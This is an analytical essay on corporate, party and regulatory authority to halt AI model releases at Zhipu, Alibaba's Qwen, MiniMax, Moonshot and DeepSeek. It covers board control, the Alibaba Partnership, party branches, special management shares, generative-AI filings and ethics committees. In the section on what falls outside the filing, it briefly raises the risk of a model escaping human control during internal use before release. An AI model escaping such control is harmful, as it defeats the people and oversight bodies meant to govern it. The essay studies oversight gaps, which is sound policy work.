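Liu Debing chairs Zhipu's board and, as an executive director, also works in the company. Zhang Peng is chief executive and general manager, so a release would by default be his decision. If the two disagreed about a release, Liu would have the stronger position because he chairs the board Zhang answers to and controls far more shares than Zhang. But Liu has only one vote on the board, so he would need other directors to overrule Zhang formally.

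Sources disagree about who Zhipu's chief scientist is. The company's prospectus and WireScreen list Zhang Bo, an elder figure of Chinese AI research, while Simply Wall St lists Tang Jie. The prospectus is the better source for who held the position at listing. The title matters little for stopping a release, because company law gives a chief scientist no powers. Even without the title, a scientist of Tang's standing could probably delay a model by telling colleagues that it was unsafe.

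Tang is also not on the board. Together, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026) and etnet's listing show that in March 2026 the board had three executive directors (Liu, Zhang Peng and Zhang Xiaohan), three non-executive directors (Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing and Wang Meng) and three independent directors. Only three of the nine, Liu, Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi, belong to the founders' group. They would need at least two more votes to stop a release or force one through at a full board meeting.

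GMT8 Press (2026) reports that Xu Wenming joined Zhipu's board as an independent director in June 2026, and that he chairs its remuneration committee and sits on its nomination committee. Hong Kong requires all listed companies to have these committees. None of these accounts mentions a safety committee, an officer responsible for safety or a procedure for approving releases. This is weak evidence that Zhipu has none of them, because a company can run a safety committee below board level without telling the exchange. Zhipu did make safety promises when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

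The filings show more about the pressure against a halt. Caijing puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at 724 million yuan and its net loss at 4.72 billion. UDN reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had spent 93% of the net proceeds from its January listing. Simply Wall St lists the chairman's pay at about 157 million yuan, more than a fifth of a year's revenue, and the chief executive's at 68 million. At a loss-making company, pay this high is probably mostly in shares. If so, the two people best placed to stop a model would personally lose money if a delay hurt the share price. They would also lose money if a disaster hurt it, but a delay is much more likely.

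### Would a release ever reach the board?

Whether a board committee that oversees risk can stop a model depends on what its members see and when. Under Hong Kong's governance code, a board should meet at least four times a year. Zhipu's prospectus lists seven new or updated models and agents among its milestones for 2025, from the reasoning model GLM-Z1 to the coding-focused GLM-4.6. A board that met quarterly would have to approve several models at once, call extra meetings or leave most releases to management.

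The same committee could do its job properly without looking at any model releases. It might receive a report every few months on data security, regulation and model safety, ask sensible questions and have the answers recorded. The company's annual report could then truthfully describe board oversight of AI risk, even if an engineer could upload the next model on a product manager's authority.

The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights at launch, as Zhipu did in 2025 with GLM-4.5, its flagship model at the time. Zhipu did not first offer the model to outsiders only through its own servers, when it could still have decided against releasing the weights. A committee with the power to reverse management's decisions, which OpenAI's board has, would be of little use if it met a week after the launch.

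A committee counts as able to stop a release only if the company must submit the model to it before publication and must obey a refusal. DeepSeek's ethics committee appears to meet the first condition for some open-weight models. Zhipu's stock exchange filings show that its board has general authority to overrule management, but not whether anyone would tell the board about a release in time to stop it.

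A second prospectus could clarify who controls Zhipu. The company also plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, where Caijing reports it wants to raise 15 billion yuan. Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026) announced in July that the coaching stage before an application was complete. Mainland rules require a prospectus to identify the company's actual controller or explain why it has none. This is a harder question than Hong Kong's 30% test, and the answer would show whether Zhipu thinks Liu, the whole founders' group or nobody can direct the company.

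The Shanghai listing would also give shareholders a narrow formal power over model development. Zhipu has earmarked 12 billion yuan of the proceeds for its general-purpose foundation models, and China's Securities Law requires shareholders' approval to spend that money on something else. Shareholders would therefore have to vote if Zhipu abandoned the project on safety grounds and wanted to redirect the funds, but they would have no such vote on publishing the resulting models.

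### From the Qwen team to Alibaba's board

Alibaba's filings describe a much larger company than Zhipu, in which Qwen is one team among many. Qwen's models come from Alibaba's Tongyi Laboratory, led by Zhou Jingren, whom WireScreen lists as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Above him is Eddie Wu, who has been chief executive of both Alibaba Cloud and the whole group since 2023. So if Wu opposed a release that Zhou wanted, there would be no separate head of the cloud business to argue for it.

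Qwen came even more directly under Wu in 2026. In March, Lin Junyang, its technical lead and the person most outsiders associated with the models, announced that he was leaving. Wu told staff that Zhou would continue to run the laboratory and that Wu would help coordinate the group's resources for it. Later that month, Alibaba moved the laboratory and its Qwen products into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, with Wu in charge.

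Lin may have had considerable authority in practice, because a technical lead usually decides whether a model is ready, and managers who know less about it tend to accept that decision. Hong Kong's rules on announcing changes of directors and chief executives didn't cover his departure, because he was neither. Anyone who read only Alibaba's mandatory leadership notices could have missed the most important change in who could delay a Qwen model's release.

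Wu is the person most likely to be able to stop a model release at Alibaba. This inference rests on his position, as there is no reported halt comparable to Liang's delay of R2. He runs a group with large businesses in shopping, logistics and cloud computing, so he probably doesn't review every small Qwen model. A reasonable guess is that Zhou decides on routine releases and Wu becomes involved when a model is commercially important or someone raises an alarm. Alibaba's choice of managers is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

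The board can remove Wu, and could presumably order him to hold back a model. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) has separate chapters on its directors, its governance, and its exemptions and waivers. The exemptions and waivers matter because some standard Hong Kong requirements do not apply to Alibaba in the usual form. Alibaba also files an annual report with the US securities regulator. Its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026) made that report available to Hong Kong investors, so the US filing tells American investors nothing about who controls Qwen that Hong Kong investors cannot also read.

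### The Alibaba Partnership

Alibaba's articles of association give the Alibaba Partnership the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. The Partnership is a group of senior people from Alibaba and its affiliates, who elect new partners themselves. It is not the kind of partnership that holds Liang's votes in DeepSeek, and its power doesn't come from owning shares.

The partners nominate candidates for the board, and shareholders vote on them at the annual meeting. If shareholders reject a candidate, the Partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. If its nominees ever make up less than a majority of the board, it can appoint more. Shareholders can therefore reject individual candidates but cannot take the majority away from the Partnership. Abolishing the Partnership's nomination right would take 95% of the votes cast at a shareholder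 meeting, which is close to impossible while the partners own even a modest number of shares.

Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) explains that Hong Kong classifies these nomination rights as a weighted voting rights structure, and warns investors about the risks. The classification can mislead because the partners' shares carry no extra votes. Their advantage is that they decide who appears on the ballot.

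The Partnership has only indirect influence over a model release. It can shape the board over years, and the board can choose the chief executive, but the Partnership has no role in approving products and cannot instruct a director how to vote on one. If most partners thought a Qwen model due out on Friday was dangerous, their nomination right would not let them stop it in time. Partners who hold senior posts could act immediately, but they would be using their authority as managers. Wu, for example, is both a partner and the chief executive, and only his position as chief executive lets him stop an upload.

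The Alibaba Partnership's role is good evidence of who controls Alibaba in the long run, but it doesn't reliably show who could stop a model release. Alibaba's party organisation and the state's special management shares in some Alibaba businesses are also separate from the chain of command.

### Alibaba's technology ethics committee

Alibaba has had an ethics body for longer than DeepSeek. In 2022 it announced a technology ethics governance committee for the group, with managers from its technology, research and legal departments and outside academics as advisers. The managers know about products before the public does, but they work for the executives whose launches they might have to oppose, and the academics' role is advisory.

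Alibaba has assigned people to think about ethics, but the committee's existence doesn't show that they can stop a launch. To have that power, they would need a rule that requires the Qwen team to submit each model and wait for approval, and that bars Wu from proceeding after a refusal. A committee with the same name and members might only write principles and train staff.

Alibaba (2025) released its fourth yearly ESG report in June 2025, and began publishing it alongside the annual report. A company would naturally describe an ethics committee in an ESG report, but the format suits a broad account of policies better than a record of decisions, because it covers the whole group once a year and also includes topics such as carbon emissions and working conditions. Even with a detailed chapter on AI ethics, readers would still have to guess about any particular Qwen model unless Alibaba reported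 how many releases the committee had reviewed and how many it had refused.

China's April 2026 ethics measures could make the committee's role more formal. If Alibaba has put its existing committee in charge of the reviews under these measures, the committee may now see models that it did not see in 2022. A published review procedure from Alibaba would be much better evidence than another description of its principles.

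### MiniMax and Moonshot

MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong one day after Zhipu, has a much clearer controller. WireScreen reports that Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder and chief executive, controlled 72.1% of the votes at listing through weighted voting rights. The entities through which he holds shares owned only 22.7% of the company after a new share sale in July 2026. Alibaba was the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6% in early August.

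Weighted voting rights attach extra votes to certain shares, up to ten per share in Hong Kong. A founder with 20.5% of a company, all in ten-vote shares, would have about 72% of its votes:

(20.5 × 10) ÷ (20.5 × 10 + 79.5) ≈ 72%

Yan can therefore elect most of MiniMax's directors by himself, and as chief executive he also runs the company from day to day. A Zhipu chief executive who defied the founders' group could hope for support from other shareholders, but MiniMax's other shareholders would lose a vote against Yan. He could almost certainly stop a release, and it is hard to see who inside the company could block one he wanted.

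Under Hong Kong's rules, the extra votes do not count when shareholders elect or remove independent directors, change the auditor or vote on certain amendments to the company's charter. Yan's 22.7% stake would carry 22.7% of the votes on these matters. Outside shareholders could therefore put a safety-minded independent director on the board, although that director would have one vote and, by default, no power over models.

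Moonshot has no comparable record, since it was still a private company in August 2026. WireScreen says Moonshot reportedly plans to restructure for a Hong Kong listing, but the timing is uncertain. Moonshot has not published a prospectus, though it could have submitted a first draft confidentially, as Hong Kong has allowed specialist technology companies to do since 2025. The exchange would normally examine the application before a draft became public, so Moonshot's board and control agreements may stay private until shortly before its shares go on sale.

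## What can a Communist Party organisation or a small state shareholding decide inside an AI company?

A Communist Party organisation inside a private Chinese company has no written power to approve or block a product. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. A special management share, a small state holding with extra rights, can include a veto, but normally only over decisions of the company that issued it.

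Registries and exchange filings contain little information about party organisations. The Company Law does not include them among the items a company must register. Prospectuses may also omit them. Ant Group already had a party committee when it issued its 750-page prospectus in October 2020, but Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, found only one mention of the party in it, in the title of a guidance document about 620 pages in. Outsiders therefore depend on party publications, local government notices and whatever companies choose to put on their websites.

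### The rules for private companies

The Party Constitution (English text in China Daily, 2023) requires a party organisation in any enterprise with at least three full party members. The smallest is a branch, and companies with many members have a committee. The members elect their leadership, but a higher-level party organisation outside the company must approve the choice of secretary.

Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) repeats the requirement and obliges companies to provide "necessary conditions" for party activities. The law covers only companies established in mainland China. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, so the requirement applies to its Chinese subsidiaries but not to the parent's board, which chooses Eddie Wu.

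The Party Constitution requires the party organisation in a private company to carry out party policy, "guide and oversee" the company's observance of the law, lead the trade union, protect the interests of staff and owners, and promote the company's healthy development. None of these duties includes deciding on products.

If DeepSeek were about to launch a model without a legally required ethics review, its party branch could object as part of its duty to oversee legal compliance. But the Party Constitution would give the branch no particular standing to stop a model that had passed every required review, even if some members still thought it was dangerous.

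The party-led trade union gives the Party an indirect route into business decisions. Under the Company Law, a company must ask for the union's opinion before it decides on restructuring, dissolution or other major business issues. If releasing a frontier model counted as a major issue, the union would be entitled to comment but would have no vote. It seems unlikely that AI developers consult their unions about models.

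The party has more power over its own members, whom it can punish with anything from a warning to expulsion. If a higher party body decided that a model should not be released and passed that decision to the company's branch, an engineer in the party would risk punishment by uploading the model. But a manager outside the party could give the job to someone else.

Few of the best-known people in Chinese AI appear to be Communist Party members. WireScreen, using a list from February 2025, marks seven of 52 leading figures as members. The seven are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive, so they include at most one of the chief executives Liang Wenfeng, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. The list may have missed some members because the party doesn't publish a membership register.

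### Why party committees are stronger in state-owned companies

Under the Party Constitution, party committees in state-owned companies "discuss and decide on major issues". The party's 2019 *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises*, published by Xinhua, set out the detailed procedure.

The party committee must study and discuss a major matter before the board or management formally decides on it. But the party secretary is generally also the chairman, and a general manager who belongs to the party serves as deputy secretary. Committee members who sit on the board must carry out the committee's decisions, so if the committee opposed a project, the chairman would be bound to oppose it at the board meeting.

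| | State-owned company | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Role in major decisions | "Discuss and decide" | "Guide and oversee" legal compliance |
| Timing | Before the board or management decides | No right to discuss matters first |
| Company charter | Must set out the party organisation's role | No party clause required |
| Party secretary | Generally also the chairman | No required management post |

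The entries for private companies reflect the Party Constitution and the Company Law.

The 2019 rules do not mention AI models, but the party committee of a state-owned developer could easily argue that they cover a major release. The matters it must discuss include major steps to carry out national strategy and important questions of production safety, social stability and social responsibility. Each committee must also draw up its own list of matters for discussion, and anyone who obtained that list could check whether it included model releases.

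DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba don't have to follow these rules, which apply only to companies that the state owns or controls through its shareholding. The state's known stakes in DeepSeek and Zhipu are far too small to give it control. Private companies can still adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and some listed ones have put party clauses in their charters.

A clause requiring prior discussion would have some legal force, because a company's articles bind its directors and senior managers. If the board passed a resolution that conflicted with the articles, a shareholder would have 60 days to ask a court to cancel it. The court would rule far too late to stop an open-weight release. The shareholder couldn't use this remedy if a manager released the model without a board resolution.

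### Alibaba's party committee

Alibaba is one of the better-documented private companies. Johnson dates its first party branch to 2000, a year after the company's founding. By 2018 Alibaba had three party committees and 7,000 party members in more than 200 branches. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) gives similar figures. The two accounts may not be independent, because Johnson took his numbers from an article by Alibaba's party secretary. A Chinese internet industry federation has since put the membership above 16,000.

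The secretary was Shao Xiaofeng, a former police investigator who joined Alibaba in 2005. He became founder Jack Ma's special assistant, then president of the payments business Alipay, and at various times served as chief risk officer and head of the film business. In his 2018 article, in a magazine that the party's central office publishes, he described his company post of secretary general as "omnipotent", with responsibility for strategy, business direction and risk. He also called himself the convenor of the Alibaba Partnership, which nominates most of the board.

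Johnson concludes that control over Alibaba's strategic decisions may have passed from Ma to a party committee system under Shao. If Shao described his job accurately, he could probably have stopped a product launch in 2018. It is much harder to tell whether that power came from the party, because Shao had been one of Ma's senior managers for more than a decade, and an executive that close to the founder could delay a launch without being party secretary.

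Shao was also writing for party officials, who would like to read that a party secretary mattered. Johnson accepts that Shao may have overstated his own importance, and cautions that nobody can independently verify the sources behind the study. But the magazine's editors presumably thought Shao's account of party work was a good example for others.

The suspension of Ant's stock market listing is a reason to doubt that party committees controlled the group's biggest decisions. Ant had its own committee, which Shao described as "parallel" to Alibaba's. Ma publicly criticised regulators in October 2020, and Ant pressed on with the listing until the authorities stopped it from outside, days before it was due. If the committees could have halted the listing, it is strange that nobody used them earlier. But party leaders may have changed their minds late, or the committees may have become stronger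 since.

The record is also too old to show much about Qwen. Johnson relies partly on a photograph, posted online in October 2018, of a chart of party units inside Alibaba Cloud, the shopping site Taobao and other subsidiaries. The chart predates both Qwen and Alibaba's 2026 reorganisation. The Qwen laboratory almost certainly has at least three party members, so it probably has a branch or shares one. But neither the chart nor Shao's article connects a party secretary to an AI model, and Shao may no longer hold the post.

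Party organisations can also answer to different superiors from the companies that contain them. Alibaba's Beijing software subsidiary belongs to the group in Hangzhou, but Johnson reports that the subsidiary's party committee answers to a party body in Beijing, which controls appointments to the subsidiary's leadership. If so, the party could instruct staff there to hold back a product without going through Wu, although Johnson acknowledges that it is difficult to say what the arrangement means in practice.

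### DeepSeek and Zhipu

It is easier to infer that DeepSeek and Zhipu have party members than to identify a party secretary at either company. The party has about 100 million members, or roughly 7% of China's population. According to Exovera's profile, DeepSeek had 139 research and development staff. If party members were as common among them as in the population, there would be about ten, and the chance of fewer than three would be well under 1%. The inference is stronger for Zhipu, which has more than 139 staff.

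Under the party's own rules, both companies should therefore have a party organisation. Von Carnap cites expert estimates that close to 100% of Chinese technology companies have one. Each company probably has a branch, but this isn't certain, because some employees may keep their party registration elsewhere and a young company may be slow to set one up.

Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* examined DeepSeek's official connections in early 2025 and does not mention a party organisation. It found that DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was one of thirty main drafters of a planned national data security standard. The government had also certified a related High-Flyer company as a "high-tech enterprise", but in 2023 it gave this status to 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province alone. These connections show that officials had noticed DeepSeek, but do not show that they could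 direct it. Jamestown Foundation found no evidence to confirm online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, was behind DeepSeek.

The absence of a party branch from such a profile is very weak evidence that DeepSeek doesn't have one. There is no public register of party units, and companies can take down what they have published. Johnson compared four years of archived copies of the website of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and found that information had disappeared, including accounts of party activity.

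Local party-building notices would be a better place to look for a party secretary's name, since Beijing's government publicly reported the new party committee at Alibaba's software subsidiary. Notices from Beijing's Haidian district would be a sensible start, because DeepSeek and Zhipu both have offices there. With a name, researchers could find out what else the secretary does at the company, but the name alone would not show that the secretary has a role in releases.

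### What a special management share can block

Special management shares are potentially stronger than party branches because the company can write the state's rights into its articles or a contract. These rights can include appointing a director, vetoing particular decisions and censoring content. The idea of such shares dates from the 1980s, when the British government kept vetoes over companies it was privatising. Von Carnap traces a similar tool in China to 2013.

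These shares usually belong to an investment vehicle, such as the China Internet Investment Fund, and rarely to a government ministry. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, typically exercises the rights. Von Carnap says analysts think the shares are few and mainly give the state more control over data and content at influential internet companies.

The social media company Weibo, one of the cases on von Carnap's list, has said in its annual reports to American investors that a state-backed company owns 1% of one of its Chinese operating companies. The state-backed company can appoint one of the operating company's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing, which an ordinary 1% shareholder could not do.

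If an AI developer granted the same rights, the state's director might be able to block a chatbot by arguing that its launch was a content decision. That argument would be harder to make about a file of model weights. The director would also have to hear about the release in time to block it, as Zhipu's board would.

The special management share reported at Alibaba is in a subsidiary, Guangzhou Antler Information Technology. Von Carnap lists the case as confirmed but does not give the size of the stake or the rights attached to it. Press reports in January 2023 put the stake at 1% and linked it to control over content on Alibaba's Youku video service and UC browser. If those reports are right, the share gives the state no direct say over the Qwen laboratory, which is in a different part of the group.

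Alibaba's browser business created Quark, a consumer AI assistant that uses Qwen models. If Antler's special rights extend to Quark, the state's representative could perhaps delay the use of a new Qwen model in the app. The laboratory could still publish the weights or offer the model through Alibaba Cloud.

von Carnap's list of confirmed cases also includes Alibaba's listed parent, again without describing any stake or rights. The entry may refer to the Antler holding from the parent's side. A separate special right at the parent would be much more important, because the state might then have a say over the managers in charge of Qwen.

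DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are not on von Carnap's list. He notes that no definitive count exists, and the list dates from May 2025, more than a year before the national AI fund reportedly obtained its vote in DeepSeek.

### Command, or staff and compliance?

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Communist Party's Private Sector Push* (2021) describes party organisations in private companies as meant to bring corporations and the state closer together. This could mean giving the company orders, or it could mean training staff, keeping the company within the law and showing officials that it is loyal.

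The argument that a party organisation can give a company orders depends more on what party leaders have demanded since 2020 than on the Party Constitution. According to Johnson, a 2020 directive on private business sought to give the party control over appointments and recruitment inside companies. Anyone who can choose a company's managers can probably get a model delayed without a formal veto. Party investigators can also detain people, and Johnson says they played a key role in pushing Ma aside. A manager who remembers this might obey a party secretary who has no formal authority over products.

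The jobs held by known members of these organisations suggest that the organisations deal mainly with staff and compliance. A deputy secretary of Ant's party committee had previously run government affairs, and Ant's chief compliance officer was a party branch secretary. Johnson finds that party committees at technology companies commonly handle government affairs, compliance and human resources. He believes that the party controls Alibaba's strategic decisions but says that it does not micromanage decisions about technology. A routine Qwen release would probably count as a decision about technology, but the release of a model that alarmed the national leadership would not.

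A party organisation can still be involved in a release through compliance work. At Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, the party committee also serves as the ethics and compliance committee. If DeepSeek's ethics committee worked this way, a party body would have formal authority to refuse some open-weight releases. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention the party. A party secretary could still sit on the committee as a department head, so it would be worth checking the members' names for party officials if DeepSeek ever published them.

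For ordinary releases, staff and compliance work is the better default explanation, because no public record shows a party secretary deciding on a model. A more powerful party organisation would not necessarily be more cautious. Shao wrote that Alibaba should actively take part in national strategy. If that strategy favoured rapid releases of open-weight models, a party committee that followed his advice might oppose a halt.

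### Evidence that would settle the question

Nearly every large technology company has a party organisation, so the presence of one doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. It is also hard to measure whether party organisations change companies' decisions. Researchers could compare technology companies with and without a party branch, but few lack one, and those are probably small or new. Researchers could instead compare companies before and after they set up a branch, but companies often do this while they are growing, when many other things are changing too.

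Johnson's case studies of Alibaba, Ant and ByteDance can show how party and company posts overlap, but they cannot measure the overlap's effect. A more informative study would compare companies whose party secretaries are executives with companies whose secretaries are not, or companies with and without a charter clause on prior discussion. It would also need to measure an outcome close to stopping a release, such as how often companies delayed products.

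When a company's executive is also its party secretary, that alone does not make clear whether the party controls the company. In a state-owned company, the overlap brings the party's decisions to the board. In a private company, the founder may have encouraged a trusted manager to become secretary so that the party branch would cause no trouble. The evidence of party control would be stronger if a district party committee had sent in a secretary from outside and the company had then made that person a senior manager.

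A clause in a company's articles of association requiring party discussion before major decisions would be clearer evidence, because it would give the party organisation formal authority to delay them. This is easier to check for Zhipu than for DeepSeek, because Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish their articles. If the company also had a list of major decisions that included model releases, there would be little doubt that the party organisation had formal authority to delay a release.

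The best evidence of effective authority would come from a disagreement, such as a case where a founder wanted to publish a model, the party secretary objected, and the company kept the weights on its own servers without a regulator having told it to.

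## Which state bodies can stop a release, and which releases do they reach?

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, can legally keep an AI chatbot from the Chinese public. This power covers services, so a developer that only publishes model weights may not need the regulator's agreement. Party branches in private companies have no comparable written power over products.

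### How the generative AI filing works

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's national internet regulator issued in 2023 with six other central government bodies, including the ministries for public security and industry. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The quoted phrase is vague, but it almost certainly covers a general public chatbot.

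In practice, a filing goes through four steps:

1. The company tests its model against a national safety standard and writes up the results.
2. It sends the report to the regulator's provincial office, along with documents such as its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials check the documents and try the service themselves.
3. The provincial office forwards the application to the national regulator, which has the final say.
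4. The national regulator adds the service to a public list, which gives the model's name, the company, the location and the date.

An app built on a model that already has a filing usually needs only to register with the provincial office.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and exceeded 600 by November 2025, according to the regulator's later notices. These figures include only successful applications, so the public list would not show a Zhipu model that officials rejected or kept sending back for changes until the company gave up.

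Regulators can also act after launch. Article 21 lets them use the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn a provider or order it to fix the problem, and in serious cases order it to suspend the service. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (PwC China, 2023) explains that the final version dropped the draft's provisions for fines and termination of services.

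App stores sometimes act before regulators do. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It told their developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解石坡 and 赵攀, 2023).

The regulator probably doesn't examine every new model before public release. The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessments after important updates. If DeepSeek put a new model behind a chatbot that already had a filing, DeepSeek's own assessment might be the only safety check before launch.

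### The algorithm registry

The algorithm registry is older than the generative AI filing. Rules on recommendation algorithms started it in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) extended it in January 2023. The deep synthesis rules cover companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service, as 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A model developer may therefore need a registry entry even if another company runs the app.

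On paper, a provider can launch a service before filing its algorithm with the registry. The 2022 rules give it ten working days after the service starts to file, and ten working days after a change to update the entry.

The published lists give each algorithm's name, company, product, purpose and filing number. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all have entries, which identify the legal entity that answers to the regulator for each algorithm. That entity may not be the one that runs the model today. Alibaba's entry in the first deep synthesis list, from June 2023, named its research subsidiary DAMO Academy, but Qwen now belongs to Alibaba Token Hub.

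Companies must also tell the regulator who is responsible for the algorithm's security, but the public lists leave that person out. That person might not be able to stop a release, because they could be a compliance manager who takes officials' calls and has no say over launches.

The national standard requires companies to put someone in charge of intellectual property in training data, and assessors interview that person. It doesn't identify anyone who must stop the launch of a dangerous model, because its model safety requirements apply to the provider as a whole.

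### What falls outside the filing

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

| Type of release | Does the filing apply? |
|---|---|
| Public chatbot in mainland China | Yes, if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
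| API open to the mainland public | Yes, on the same condition, because the Measures count interfaces as services |
| API only for customers abroad | No |
| Internal use by the developer | No |
| Open weights | Not mentioned, and probably not |

Regulators deliberately excluded research and internal use. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) highlights this exclusion in the final text, and the firm's comparison with the April 2023 draft shows that regulators deleted the words "research and develop" from the article on scope. DeepSeek could therefore use a powerful new model internally for months without a filing. This is a large gap if the worry is that a model could escape human control, since that could happen before release.

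The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, even if the provider is abroad. If a company abroad offers a non-compliant service to people in mainland China, Article 20 lets the regulator have other agencies block it. The Measures don't apply to Zhipu if it sells API access only to customers abroad, because it isn't serving the mainland public.

Open weights are the hardest case. The more natural reading of Article 22 is that whoever uses a weights file to run a public chatbot in China has to make the filing, because the file generates nothing until somebody runs it. But the article covers services that companies provide through interfaces "and other means", and a regulator could argue that publishing weights is one of those means.

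An article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, gives this reading some support by describing open-source exemptions as part of China's regulatory framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites the article. Both companies benefit from such exemptions, so their staff are not neutral sources.

Export controls might also reach open weights. China's catalogue of restricted technology exports has included some AI techniques since 2020, and the commerce ministry could try to treat a worldwide upload as an export. It is unclear whether the catalogue covers general-purpose models.

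Regulators can still restrict who uses software after it becomes public. Zhang and colleagues describe how the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators responded by restricting its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. They could similarly restrict the use of a dangerous open-weight model, but the restrictions would not affect copies abroad.

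### Ethics committees that the law requires

China's general rules on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions to set up a review committee. The committee must have at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's ethics committee has the same minimum size and structure, which is further evidence that the company designed it to comply with the law.

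Under these rules, a committee can approve a project, require changes or refuse it, and can later suspend or end it. Work that needs review must not begin without approval. The committee therefore has formal authority to block a project, although the company chooses its members.

An AI-specific version of the general rules took effect on 2 April 2026, the day ten government departments published it, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) dates the measures to 20 March, which is probably when officials signed them. According to the law firm, organisations must set up committees and review AI activities that may pose ethical risks. Some activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. The AI-specific measures probably follow the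 general rules, in which case these committees can also refuse a project.

Ethics review could cover more than the generative AI filing because it applies to research and development. A company can't avoid it just by keeping a model internal or publishing the weights without offering a chatbot.

The timing is a weakness because a committee may approve a training project months before anyone knows what the model can do. The general rules call for follow-up reviews, normally at least once a year, but a developer can train and release several models in that time. DeepSeek's policy reduces this problem for some open-weight models by requiring approval before publication.

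### How ByteDance and Alibaba switched off their custom agents

In July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew a popular feature from Doubao and Qwen, two of China's biggest chatbots, because of new rules on human-like AI services. The feature had let users create agents with their own personalities, including tutors, role-playing characters and companions. The internet regulator and four other bodies had issued the rules on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July.

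*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao told users on the evening of 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Qwen announced the next morning that it would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese state media linked the shutdowns to compliance with the rules.

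The rules almost certainly caused the shutdowns, since three competitors are unlikely to have dropped the same feature within weeks of each other by coincidence. But the rules do not ban AI companions for adults. According to Latham & Watkins, a provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial regulator before launching it or adding such features, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. ByteDance and Alibaba could have tried to keep the agents by meeting these requirements.

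The notice from Doubao, ByteDance's main chatbot, directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. ByteDance seems to have still wanted to offer AI companions, but not inside Doubao.

Alibaba may have removed more than it had to. The rules exclude work assistants and educational tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction, but Alibaba withdrew Qwen's agent functions broadly, perhaps because a company can't easily predict which user-created tutors will become romantic companions. Officials may also have privately asked for more than the rules required.

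The fines are too small to explain such caution. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about US$30,000, while Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check that companies have completed their assessments. ByteDance presumably cared far more about avoiding disruption to Doubao than about keeping the agents.

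The state set the conditions and the companies appear to have chosen how to respond, but the notices do not identify who made the choice. At Alibaba it was probably Eddie Wu, whose business group includes the Qwen products, or someone under him. The case shows that these companies can withdraw a feature within days, but it is little evidence of who could stop a model, because the chatbots stayed online and nobody had to recall any weights.

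The new rules require a provider that discovers major safety risks in a human-like service to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. Regulators can also summon the company's legal representative or principal officer for an interview. If DeepSeek offered such a service and Pei Tian were still its legal representative, regulators could summon Pei even if Liang Wenfeng made all the decisions.

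### Do regulators hold the only provable veto?

The case for this view is that published rules set out regulators' legal powers over AI services, while the companies have mostly kept their internal rules private. Anyone can read the rule that lets officials suspend a chatbot, but a founder's power to stop a release can only be inferred from their control of the votes.

I would not go as far as "only", since DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also gives a named body the power to approve some releases.

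However, that policy is DeepSeek's own, so the company can rewrite it, unlike the Interim Measures. Regulators can veto a release, but there is no published case of them refusing a named model from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba.

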